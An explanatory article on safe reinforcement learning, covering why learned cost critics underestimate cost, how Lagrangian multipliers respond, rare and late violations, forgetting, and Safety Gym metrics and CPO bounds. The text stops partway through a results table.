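# Underestimated cost values and rare violations in safe reinforcement learning

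## How safe reinforcement learning uses a learned estimate of cost

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records unsafe events. The program must then earn as much reward as possible while keeping the accumulated cost under a limit. Many methods train a neural network to predict future cost and adjust the program's behaviour according to that prediction. These predictions tend to be too low, especially when unsafe events are rare or come late, so training can settle on behaviour whose predicted cost is under the limit but whose actual cost exceeds it.

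In one example task, a small robot has to drive to a goal while staying out of circular patches on the floor, called hazards. The program that controls the robot is the agent. At every time step, it reads the state (the robot's speed, the direction of the goal and the distance to nearby hazards) and outputs an action, which sets how hard the robot turns and accelerates. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, here a neural network with some randomness in its output. Driving towards the goal earns reward, and reaching it earns more. Each run, called an episode, ends after 1,000 steps, and the robot starts again on a new layout. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

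Algorithms usually weight near rewards more heavily than distant ones. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead gets about 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps ahead gets less than 1%.

### The constrained problem

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued against keeping the robot out of the hazards by subtracting a penalty from its reward, because a designer can't check before training which size of penalty produces which level of safety. The robot learns to cut through the hazards if the penalty is too small, and may fail to learn anything if it is too severe. They proposed using a reward for the task and a separate cost for safety, with a limit on the cost. In Safety Gym, the set of simulated robot tasks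 they released with the paper, the cost is by default 1 at any step on which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise.

The standard mathematical form of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward function r, a cost function c and a cost limit d. The task is to find the policy that solves

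maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d,

where the sums run over the steps of an episode and E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy would produce. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, call the sum of costs in one episode the cost-return. It is a random quantity: the same policy meets different layouts and collects different amounts of cost. A common limit is d = 25, which over 1,000 steps lets the robot spend 2.5% of its time in hazards. *CRAX* (2026), a recent benchmark, still uses that figure and calls a policy safe when its average cost over 128 test episodes stays below 25.

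Because the constraint concerns an average, it permits a good deal. A robot that drives nine clean episodes and then spends 250 steps in hazards during the tenth has an average of 25 and meets the limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the guarantee as purely statistical for this reason: individual violations remain possible however well the algorithm works. (Some methods limit the average of the worst episodes instead, a quantity known as conditional value at risk.)

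### Predicting future cost

A robot heading for a hazard at full speed incurs no cost at this step but a high cost a few steps later, so it has to predict later costs to decide whether to brake now. It does this with a cost critic, a neural network that takes a state s and an action a and outputs Q_c(s, a), the predicted total discounted cost if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. A second network, the reward critic, predicts reward in the same way.

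The simplest way to train such a network would be to wait until the episode ends, add up the costs and correct the prediction. Most algorithms use temporal-difference learning instead, which corrects the prediction after a single step. The robot takes action a in state s, incurs cost c and arrives in state s′, where the policy would choose action a′. The training target for the first prediction is then

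c + γ Q_c(s′, a′),

the cost just observed plus the discounted value of the next prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 3.0 for the present state, the step itself costs nothing, and the prediction for the next state is 4.0. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 4.0 = 3.96, and an update that goes a tenth of the way moves the prediction from 3.0 to about 3.1. Over many such updates, information about a hazard travels backwards, first to the state just before the robot enters it, then to the state before that.

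The method uses data efficiently because every step yields a training example, but the critic learns partly from its own predictions. If the correct value for the next state was 5.0, the target should have been 4.95, and nothing the robot observed at this step would reveal that the target was too low. The critic would then learn to predict too low a value for the current state as well.

There is also a mismatch of units. The critic predicts a discounted sum, while the limit of 25 applies to a plain count over the episode. The usual conversion, which Yang and colleagues adopt, assumes that cost arrives evenly, d/T at each of the T steps. Discounting these equal amounts from the first step and adding them up gives the discounted limit

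d(1 − γ^T) / ((1 − γ)T).

With γ = 0.99, T = 1,000 and d = 25, the term γ^T is practically zero and the result is about 25 × 100 / 1,000 = 2.5.

Yang and colleagues concede that the assumption is not strictly correct, since episodes often begin without any cost. How much this matters depends on which states the discounted cost is measured from. Suppose the robot drives safely for 500 steps and then sits in a hazard for the remaining 500. Its cost-return is 500, twenty times the limit of 25, but the discounted cost from the first step is only 0.65, well below the converted limit of 2.5. Their defence is that the algorithm considers future cost from every state it has stored, early and late. The example supports this defence, because the average discounted cost over all 1,000 states of the episode is about 50, again twenty times the converted limit. With this averaging, each unsafe step adds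 roughly 0.1, so 2.5 does correspond to 25 unsafe steps, except that unsafe steps near the start of an episode add less because few states come before them.

### Training the policy from stored experience

The policy (the actor) and the critics train together in an arrangement called actor-critic. The policy produces behaviour, the critics learn to predict the reward and cost of that behaviour, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with higher predicted reward and lower predicted cost. Because this changes the policy, the critics have to learn again, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

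Algorithms differ in which data they use for this. An on-policy method collects a batch of experience with the current policy, updates the networks and discards the batch. An off-policy method keeps its experience in a replay buffer, a store of past steps that it samples at random for every update. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes the buffer as a sliding window. In its example with a simulated running robot, the buffer holds 100,000 steps, and new steps replace the oldest.

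Reusing old data is especially useful when mistakes have serious consequences. Every step of real experience risks a collision, so a method that needs fewer steps will usually incur less training cost, meaning the cost that accumulates while the robot is still learning. Yang and colleagues give this as their reason for working off-policy. However, most of the data in the buffer then comes from earlier policies, and the critic has to use it to predict the current policy's cost, which leaves more room for error.

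### The multiplier

The algorithm still needs an exchange rate between reward and cost. A fixed rate would bring back the penalty that Ray and colleagues rejected, so the most common approach, the Lagrangian method, adjusts the rate during training. It replaces the constrained problem with

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where J_r and J_c are the expected return and expected cost of policy π, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For any given λ, the policy improves its reward minus λ times its cost. The multiplier meanwhile follows the rule

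λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d)),

in which η is a small step size and Ĵ_c is the current estimate of the policy's cost. If the estimate lies above the limit, cost becomes more expensive. If the estimate lies below, cost becomes cheaper, down to a floor of zero, where the policy ignores it.

The most common off-policy algorithm in this literature is SAC-Lagrangian, or SAC-Lag. It adds a cost critic and a multiplier λ to soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions so that it continues to explore. The policy update minimises −Q_r + λQ_c, plus the term for randomness, over states from the replay buffer. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes a version in which Ĵ_c is the cost critic's average prediction over a batch of those same stored states. The critic's predictions therefore affect both which actions the policy favours and how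 much weight λ gives to cost.

A numerical example shows how the second use can go wrong. Suppose the discounted limit is 2.5, the multiplier is 1.0 and the step size is 0.1. The policy's true discounted cost is 2.8, or about 28 unsafe steps per episode, but the critic's estimate is 2.4, or about 24. With the true value, the multiplier would rise to 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.03. With the estimate, it falls to 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. If nothing else changed, a hundred updates would take it to 4.0 in the first case and to zero in the second. Using the estimate therefore reduces the penalty for unsafe steps even though the policy already exceeds the limit.

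The size of the error matters less here than whether the estimate and the true cost fall on opposite sides of the limit, which sends the multiplier the wrong way. An estimate of 2.6 for a true cost of 3.0 is just as far off, but both numbers are above the limit of 2.5, so the multiplier moves the right way, only too slowly. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case. For a fixed policy with cost c, the multiplier's objective is λ(d − c), and the value of λ that minimises it jumps from zero to the largest permitted value as c crosses d. Practical algorithms take small steps, so the multiplier changes more gradually, but the direction of every step still depends on which side of the limit the estimate falls.

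Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that errors in reward predictions matter much less than errors in cost predictions. Suppose three routes to the goal have true returns of 10, 8 and 5, and the reward critic predicts 6, 4 and 1. Every prediction is 4 too low, but the policy still picks the best route because only the order matters. Cost predictions have to be accurate in absolute terms because the multiplier update compares them with a fixed number.

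If the cost critic's estimates are too low by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels when the policy compares actions and does harm only through the multiplier. With a constant gap of 0.4, the multiplier stops falling only when the estimate reaches 2.5, at which point the true cost is 2.9. In effect, the algorithm enforces a limit of 29 unsafe steps instead of the 25 its designer set.

Underestimating cost is a different fault from the oscillation for which Lagrangian methods are better known. In the cycle Liu and colleagues describe, the multiplier falls once the policy is safe, reward then dominates the update, and the policy drifts back over the limit. This can happen even with a perfect critic, but the estimated cost then exceeds the limit too, and the multiplier rises again. If the critic's estimates are too low, the multiplier doesn't start to rise until the true cost is well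 past the limit.

One remedy is to check the critic's predictions against the costs the robot has incurred. Liu and colleagues do this when their method searches for safer actions near the one the policy proposes. They calculate the critic's average output minus the average discounted cost of recent episodes, then subtract the result from each prediction. They call this a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and different amounts of remaining time. In the soft actor-critic version of their algorithm, Yu and colleagues compute the multiplier from the measured costs of recent episodes rather than from the critic's predictions. The policy still depends on the critic to distinguish costly actions from harmless ones.

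Yang and colleagues seem to have encountered the uncorrected problem in their own experiments. On a Safety Gym task similar to the running example, with d = 25, the multiplier of their SAC-Lagrangian agent quickly dropped to a small value and stayed there, as it should when a policy meets its limit. But the finished policy averaged 40.39 unsafe steps per episode. On a harder task, where a wheeled robot must press buttons, the multiplier behaved the same way and the average was 65.03. They infer that the critic's estimate had converged to a value below the limit, after which the algorithm stopped making the policy safer.

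## Why learned cost estimates come out too low

An algorithm can underestimate cost for four reasons. A policy that favors actions with low estimated cost tends to choose the ones whose cost the critic underestimates. Rare violations may never appear in the data. Discounting reduces the weight of violations that occur late in an episode. A critic can also lose what it learned about a danger once the policy stops encountering it.

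Experiments usually measure the combined effect of these mechanisms. Wu and colleagues compared critics' predictions with the costs the policies went on to incur, as did Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. Between them they tested three algorithms, and the predictions were too low in all three. Both groups attribute the gap to the search for low-cost actions, but the size of the gap doesn't reveal its cause, and the other mechanisms may have contributed. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still name biased cost estimates as one of two reasons why off-policy methods break their limits.

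### Picking the lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose the robot can choose among five actions, each with a true future cost of 10. The critic's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, so it might predict 11.8, 9.1, 7.4, 10.6 and 12.3. The robot takes the third action because it has the lowest predicted cost, but the true cost is still 10.

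Each of the five predictions is right on average, but the lowest is too low on average. The lowest of five standard normal draws averages −1.163, so the lowest prediction averages 10 − 2 × 1.163, or about 7.7.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, described this effect for rewards, where it has the opposite sign. They studied Q-learning, an algorithm whose training target contains the highest predicted value among the possible next actions. If n actions have the same true value and the errors are uniform between −ε and ε, a single update overestimates the value by

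γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

on average. Replacing the maximum with a minimum turns this into an underestimate of the same size. Uniform errors with a standard deviation of 2 reach out to ε = 3.46, so five actions and γ = 0.99 give a bias of 2.29, almost the same as in the normal case.

This is the largest bias the formula allows, because all the actions are equally good. If one action cost 10 and the other four cost 20, the noise would rarely change which action was chosen, and the predicted cost of the chosen action would average about 10. Thrun and Schwartz expected a bias near the maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, and little bias in games with few good moves. A robot steering between hazards looks much more like the navigation case.

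This bias also requires errors that differ between actions. If the critic's five predictions were all off by the same amount, taking the lowest would add no bias. The bias would also disappear if the robot chose an action with one critic and estimated its cost with a second critic whose errors were independent, because the second critic's error would be unrelated to the choice.

### What changes when a policy does the choosing

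Most cost critics in safe reinforcement learning are trained on a target that uses the action the policy would take next, rather than a minimum over actions. *Safety Modulation* (2025) explains that cost is a by-product of actions the agent takes for reward, so there is no "best cost" action to put into the target. The argument about minimums therefore needs another step before it applies to these critics.

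Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, supplied that step for rewards. They imagined two versions of the policy after one small update. One follows the critic's estimates and the other follows the true values, which no real algorithm knows. With the signs reversed for cost, let Q̂ be the estimated cost and Q the true cost, both averaged over states. Let π̂ be the policy that followed the estimates and π* the one that followed the truth. Then

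Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π*) ≤ Q(π*) ≤ Q(π̂).

The first inequality holds because π̂ moved in the direction that lowers the estimated cost fastest, so no other step of the same small size lowers it more. The last one holds for the same reason, with π* and the true cost. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not overestimate the cost of π* on average, which is true of any unbiased critic. Together, the inequalities imply that π̂, the policy the algorithm produces, has an estimated cost no higher than its true cost.

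The argument covers small updates of a deterministic policy, but not a critic that already overestimates. Under those conditions, it shows that updating the policy can create a bias even though the algorithm doesn't explicitly take a minimum.

Fujimoto and colleagues also checked the reward version in practice. They trained a standard actor-critic algorithm on two simulated walking robots and compared its average prediction over 10,000 states with the returns from 1,000 episodes. The predictions were clearly too high. To correct this, they trained two critics and used the lower prediction in the target. A cost critic needs the higher prediction instead, because using the lower one adds a second minimum and makes the underestimation worse.

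In the constrained problem, the policy minimises −Q_r + λQ_c, so, as Wu and colleagues note, it favours low cost estimates only while the multiplier λ is above zero. If the reward predictions in the earlier example of five equal actions have independent errors of the same size as the cost predictions, the chosen action's predicted cost still averages 7.7 with λ = 10. It averages 8.4 with λ = 1 and 9.8 with λ = 0.1, and there is no bias with λ = 0. The bias is therefore largest when the algorithm puts the most weight on reducing cost, which is also when the policy is most likely to be over the limit.

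Experience can correct some of these underestimates. If a robot takes an action because its predicted cost is too low, it incurs the real cost and stores it. Overestimates are not corrected this way because the policy avoids those actions, but they are harmless for safety. However, each network update also shifts predictions for other actions, which creates new errors, and the policy can then select actions whose predicted costs have become too low. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) applies the same argument to offline learning, where the algorithm trains on a fixed set of recorded data and underestimates stay uncorrected because the robot never tries the actions.

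### How small errors add up

Because the critic learns partly from its own predictions, a bias in one update spreads to earlier states. Fujimoto and colleagues write δ for the error that remains after an update. For cost, the prediction then satisfies

Q̂(s_t, a_t) = c_t + γ E[Q̂(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})] − δ_t.

Substituting the same equation for the next prediction, and again for the one after that, gives

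Q̂(s_t, a_t) = E[Σ γ^k (c_{t+k} − δ_{t+k})].

The critic has learned the discounted sum of future costs minus the discounted sum of future errors. Random errors partly cancel in that sum, while a consistent one accumulates. If every update leaves the prediction 0.1 too low, the total is

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

With only 100 steps of the episode left, it is 6.3.

The limit of 25 unsafe steps corresponds to a discounted limit of only 2.5, so much smaller errors matter. If each update underestimates the cost value by 0.025, the errors add up to 2.5, and a policy at twice its limit appears to be exactly at the limit. An error of just 0.004 per update is enough to produce the gap of 0.4 that effectively raised the limit from 25 to 29.

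A bias of 10 would push most predictions below zero, which an unrestricted network can output even though true costs are never negative. Thrun and Schwartz saw the corresponding overestimation of rewards in a simulated robot that had to reach a goal around an obstacle. No true value could exceed 1, but with one type of network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more. Even with the method that worked best, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. A smaller discount factor limits how far the error accumulates. At γ = 0.9, a shortfall of 0.1 grows only to 1. But a smaller discount factor also makes the critic give less weight to violations that come late.

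### Violations too rare to appear in the data

The calculations so far don't depend on how often violations happen, but rarity causes a separate problem. If a policy has a violation in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, the probability that 500 episodes contain none is 0.999^500, or 61%. In most cases, then, an algorithm with data from 500 episodes has no evidence that the policy is ever unsafe.

The critic can learn from a violation in the replay buffer only when an update samples it. Suppose 1 in 10,000 stored steps is a violation and each update uses a random batch of 256 steps. About 97% of batches (0.9999^256) then contain no violation, so every observed cost in them is zero and the critic learns only from its own predictions.

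When violations are rare, most training runs can underestimate the average cost even though the estimate is, strictly speaking, unbiased. Suppose 1 episode in 1,000 is bad and costs 500, so that the true average is 0.5. After 500 episodes, 61% of training runs would include no bad episodes and give an estimate of 0. Another 30% would include one and give an estimate of 1.0, twice the true value, and the remaining 9% would give higher estimates still. The average over all runs is exactly 0.5, but someone who trains a single robot gets only one run, which will probably give an estimate that is too low.

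An event this rare can't push the average cost over the usual limit of 25. Even if the robot spent all 1,000 steps of the bad episode in hazards, that would add only 1 to the average. Rarity therefore matters when the limit is close to zero, or when bad episodes are common enough to break the limit but too rare to appear reliably in the sample. As an example of the second case, suppose the robot gets stuck in a hazard for 600 steps in 1 of every 20 episodes, so its average cost is 30. If an algorithm sets its multiplier from the last ten episodes, those episodes contain no cost 60% of the time, and the algorithm lowers the multiplier. The other 40% of the time, it raises the multiplier by a larger amount, so with small steps the multiplier still rises overall. With large steps, the penalty can disappear between bad episodes.

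Measuring cost directly may not be enough, though. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) trains policies inside a learned simulator and sets the multiplier from the measured cost of real episodes. It gives an example where this fails, with two actions and a cost limit of 0. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. The simulator's training data contain no instance of the unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The policy picks the unsafe action, the measured cost is 1, and the multiplier goes up. The multiplier then grows without bound, but because it is applied to a predicted cost of 0, the policy keeps picking the unsafe action.

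The example assumes that the simulator keeps missing an event that now happens in every episode. In a working system, those episodes would enter the training data and the event would no longer be rare. The example better describes the early phase, or a simulator too coarse to represent the event. A broken limit also doesn't prove that the cost was underestimated. On one of Shmueli and Shperberg's robot tasks, the agent exceeded a tight cost limit with the learned multiplier but stayed within it when cost and reward had equal weight, using the same cost predictions. The predictions were good enough there, and the multiplier had risen too slowly.

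Violations also become rarer as training succeeds, and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) points out that this makes safety feedback sparse. If a policy's violation rate falls by a factor of ten, collecting the same number of violations takes about ten times as many episodes.

### Violations that come late

As with the robot that spent the last 500 steps in a hazard, violations late in an episode barely affect the discounted cost measured from the start. If the robot has 100 violations, all after step 500, its total is four times the limit of 25, but they contribute at most 0.66, well under the discounted limit of 2.5. (If they fill steps 500 to 599, the exact figure is 0.42.)

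A critic can predict the true discounted cost correctly and still give a number that is too low to compare with a limit on the undiscounted count. Gao and colleagues, for instance, define the constraint as a discounted sum from the initial state, so this problem can arise however accurate the critic is.

Averaging over all the states of the episode, as Yang and colleagues do in defending their conversion, removes the effect if every step has equal weight. Here the average is about 10, again four times the limit. The constraint in Wu and colleagues' formulation is an average over the states the policy visits, so it can remove the effect in the same way.

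The average must give every state equal weight. Derivations of policy updates, including the one by Gao and colleagues, often discount the states too, weighting a state at step t in proportion to γ^t. In the same example, this makes the average 2.26, and the policy passes again.

Even a correct average helps only the multiplier. Suppose the robot commits at step 100 to a corridor where it will later have those 100 violations. The correct discounted cost of that choice is about 1.1, compared with 63 if the violations began immediately. With γ = 0.9, the cost of the choice would be practically zero. The multiplier may rise as it should, but a cost this small does little to steer the policy toward a different corridor.

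Delay can also cause a real error in the critic, because information about a violation spreads slowly to earlier states. If a critic stores a separate number for every state, starts them all at zero, and repeatedly replays one recorded episode from beginning to end, the first pass changes only the prediction at the violation. The second pass reaches one step further back, and a state 50 steps before the violation stays at zero for 50 passes. Neural networks spread the information faster because similar states share weights, but a critic that starts near zero still underestimates the cost of states leading to a violation until the information reaches them.

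For *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) recorded 5,000 episodes of simulated motorway driving. They stopped each episode when the car came too close to another vehicle and assigned a cost of 1 to the last step only. A critic trained on these labels predicted a high cost at that step and almost none elsewhere, even when the car was already dangerously close to others.

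They then trained a second network to predict from the first part of an episode whether it would end in a violation. If that prediction jumps from 0.2 to 0.7 at some step, the step receives a cost of 0.5. The costs in each episode still add up to the original total. With these new costs as labels, the predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic, and violation rates fell roughly fivefold on this task and on one with a robot arm. They prove that moving the costs doesn't change which policies are permitted, but the proof covers only undiscounted totals. With discounting, a cost counts for more when it moves to an earlier step, so some of the improvement may come from a stricter constraint rather than better learning.

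### Dangers the critic forgets

A critic's cost estimates for a hazard need to stay accurate while the policy avoids it. Suppose there are 1,000 violations in the first 100,000 steps and none afterwards. A buffer that holds only the latest 100,000 steps will have lost all the violations by step 200,000. If the buffer keeps every step, violations make up 1 step in 10,000 after 10 million steps, and 97% of batches contain none. Because the network uses the same weights for all states, training on safe states can also change its predictions for dangerous ones, and the policy may then drift back towards the hazard.

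*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a simple game. A player stands on a slope and moves left or right in small steps. The reward increases with height, but a player who goes past the top falls off and the episode ends. A deep Q-network, which combines Q-learning with a neural network, soon learned to stop short of the edge. With further training, it went back to moving right in every position and kept falling off periodically. On Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the same algorithm settled into a constant failure rate.

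Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. This network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and the algorithm never discards a stored dangerous state. The algorithm multiplies the predicted probability by a fixed factor and subtracts the result from the Q-network's training target. In the slope game, every agent with this addition stopped dying within 14 runs.

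The results on Atari games, where a lost life counted as a catastrophe, were less consistent. On Asteroids the agent lost fewer lives and scored higher. On Seaquest it scored higher but lost lives at about the same rate, possibly because it had found a strategy that earned enough points to make up for the lost lives.

Two details suggest that forgetting is not the whole explanation. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often without the second network, and this did no better than the ordinary algorithm. It should have helped if the only problem were that dangerous examples had become scarce. Intrinsic fear itself also failed in some Cart-Pole runs, where the second network gave a warning only during the last five moves, too late to save the pole. A warning that starts 20 moves ahead addresses delay as well as forgetting, and the experiments don't separate the two.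 The experiments also had no separate cost signal, so the knowledge the network lost was about reward.

Peng and Billard (2024) show forgetting more directly in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*. Their networks learn which states are forbidden by comparing an expert's demonstrations with the behaviour of a reward-seeking policy. They mapped what an earlier method of this kind learned as a point robot navigated around an obstacle. After 18 rounds of training, that method's network marked most of the forbidden area correctly. By round 26, the policy had come to resemble the demonstrations, and the network no longer marked part of the area as forbidden. By round 30, the robot had entered the forbidden area.

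That sequence is a single example, but Peng and Billard also tested a remedy over five runs. Their method stores the states it classifies most clearly as forbidden and reuses them in later rounds. Without this memory, the match between the learned and true forbidden areas kept oscillating on the obstacle task. With a single straight wall, the memory made little difference. The network classifies states rather than predicting future cost, so the result applies to cost critics only by analogy.

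*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) examines forgetting across tasks. In one test, a robot arm had to do a series of household jobs without tipping over a coffee mug. Costs could rise when the job changed, even though the states that mattered for safety stayed the same. Constrained policy optimisation lost its safe behaviour most drastically. It is an on-policy method, so it had no stored violations to learn from again. However, some of the extra cost may have come from the arm being clumsy at first on each new job.

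### A low average and a hidden bad episode

All four mechanisms concern the average cost. A policy can also be dangerous when the estimate of its average is correct.

If the limit on average cost is 25, a policy with a true average of 30 and an estimated average of 22 breaks the limit unnoticed. A second policy has no cost in 96 of every 100 episodes and a cost of 500 in the other 4. Its true average is 20, which the critic estimates correctly, so it meets the limit despite the 4 high-cost episodes.

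A better estimate of the average cost-return corrects the underestimation but does not address rare violations. Limiting those violations also requires a constraint on cost in the worst episodes and a critic that predicts how the cost-return varies.

The two cases can be hard to tell apart in tests. Comparing the critic's predictions with the average measured cost reveals the first problem, and checking the cost of each episode separately reveals the second. But a test of 20 episodes with the second policy has a 44% chance of containing no bad episode. The measured average is then zero, and the critic's correct cost estimate of 20 looks far too high.

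A critic that predicts the whole range of outcomes can still underestimate costs. A policy trained to choose actions with a low predicted worst case also tends to choose actions whose worst case the critic underestimates. There is also less data to correct this error, because the worst 4% of 500 episodes is only 20 episodes.

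## Safety Gym and the counting of violations

Experiments on cost critics often use the same simulated robot tasks and report the same metric, the average cost per episode. This average can be under the limit even if the robot committed hundreds of thousands of violations during training.

### The benchmark and its successor

Safety Gym combines three robots with three tasks. Point moves on a flat plane, with one motor for turning and one for driving. Car has two driven wheels that it must coordinate. Doggo has four legs and must learn to walk first. The robot must drive to a goal, press a highlighted button or push a box to a goal. Each combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 contains no dangers, so researchers can check whether an algorithm learns the task. Levels 1 and 2 add dangers, more densely at level 2, so 18 of the 27 environments have a cost.

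Hazards are one of five kinds of danger. The robot can also hit fragile vases, run into pillars, press the wrong button or touch gremlins, which are objects that move around. Ray and colleagues combined all of these into a single cost in their experiments, which was 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction. A robot that touches a gremlin while standing in a hazard therefore gets the same cost for that step as one that only stands in the hazard. A robot that takes ten steps to cross a hazard has ten violations, while a brief collision may count as one.

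Safety Gym lets the user choose the cost limit. Ray and colleagues chose 25 for their experiments.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on newer software after support for an underlying component ended. It added two robots, tasks with camera images, multi-agent tasks, and velocity tasks, in which a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward by running but must stay under a speed limit. It also included a library of 16 algorithms. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team, introduced a larger library and reported results on some of the same tasks.

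### Five measures of cost

Suppose a robot trains for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. It incurs a cost of 100 in each of the first 2,000 episodes. After that, nine episodes in ten have zero cost and the tenth has a cost of 200. The common measures give very different results for this run.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average episode cost | Mean cost-return of recent episodes | 20 |
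| Cost rate | Total cost divided by all training steps | 0.036 |
| Cumulative failures | Sum of all violations during training | 360,000 |
| Share of episodes over the limit | Episodes that cost more than 25, divided by all episodes | 28% over the whole run, 10% at the end |
| Test cost | Mean cost-return of the finished policy in separate episodes | 20 on average |

The finished policy meets the limit of 25, but the training run as a whole does not. Its cost rate of 0.036 means 36 unsafe steps per 1,000, while the limit corresponds to a rate of 0.025.

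Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the cost rate alongside the final policy's return and cost. Some earlier papers had compared learning curves by eye, and others had counted every entry into an unsafe state. Like those counts, the cost rate includes every violation, but it can be compared between runs of different lengths. Ray and colleagues decided against counting only the cost above the limit because, in their view, equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk.

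They acknowledged two weaknesses of the cost rate. A run whose cost swings up and down can have the same rate as a steady one, and a long run can average away a bad start. If the robot in the example trained for 50 million steps instead of 10 million, its cost rate would fall to 0.023 and meet the target, even though its total violations would rise to 1.16 million.

Costs during training matter if the robot learns in the real world. OpenAI's benchmark announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Yet *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmark papers compare only the final policy's return and cost. Practice still varies. Experiments with conservative critics often count cumulative failures, while Li and Kooij apply the same limit to training and tests.

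### Constrained policy optimisation and its bound

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) aimed to keep every policy within the cost limit throughout training. A Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier gradually, so the penalty can lag behind the cost. Their algorithm, CPO, instead computes the weight on cost from scratch at every update.

CPO collects a batch of episodes with the current policy π_k and then looks for a new policy with higher predicted reward. The new policy has to satisfy two conditions. The first is that its predicted cost stays within the limit:

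J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d.

J_c(π_k) is the current policy's discounted cost. The advantage A_c(s, a) is the extra future cost of action a compared with the current policy's average action in state s. E averages over states the current policy visits and actions the new policy would choose there. The second condition keeps the new policy close to the current one by requiring that their average KL divergence, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, not exceed δ.

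The predicted cost is only approximate because the new policy will visit different states. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how wrong it can be:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

ε is the largest change, up or down, in the average discounted cost from any state when the new policy chooses one action there and the current policy chooses all the later ones. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a different action can alter all the states that follow, and the other because costs add up over those states.

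With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is

√0.02 × 0.99 × ε / 0.01² ≈ 1,400ε.

With a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted cost can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound gives no information once ε reaches about 0.07. A small change in the policy can make ε that large. Suppose that in one state the new policy's action makes it one percentage point more likely that the robot spends the next ten steps in a hazard. Those steps have a discounted cost of about 9.6, so ε is at least 0.096 and the extra term is at least 134. Even to guarantee that the cost stays below 5, twice the discounted limit, ε would have to be under 0.0018. In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995, which raises the extra term to about 5,600ε.

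The bound describes the worst case, and a typical update may do far better. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably stays within the limit, but its steps would be too small in practice, so they accepted the weaker guarantee.

The proof also assumes exact values for the current cost and the advantages, but the working algorithm estimates both from a limited batch and uses a learned cost critic for the advantages. CPO's critic is among those that Gao and colleagues found to underestimate cost. An error that is the same for every action does little harm, because the costs in the batch still show whether the current policy is over the limit. If the error differs between actions, CPO can choose a policy change that raises the true cost while the predicted cost stays within the limit.

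### What the benchmark runs found

In the 2017 experiments, simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a narrow safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method sometimes overshot it. Most of these runs had a safety margin, though, because CPO constrained the true cost plus the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. The main comparison used this larger cost. When Achiam and colleagues checked the true cost separately, CPO came close to the limit even without the margin.

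The 2019 benchmark, which Achiam also co-wrote, reached the opposite conclusion. It compared CPO with PPO and TRPO, two on-policy algorithms that restrict how far each update moves the policy, and with Lagrangian versions of both. The results below are averages over the 18 tasks, with three training runs per task, relative to unconstrained PPO. The third column gives the final policy's average cost above the limit, counting policies under the limit as zero.

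| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
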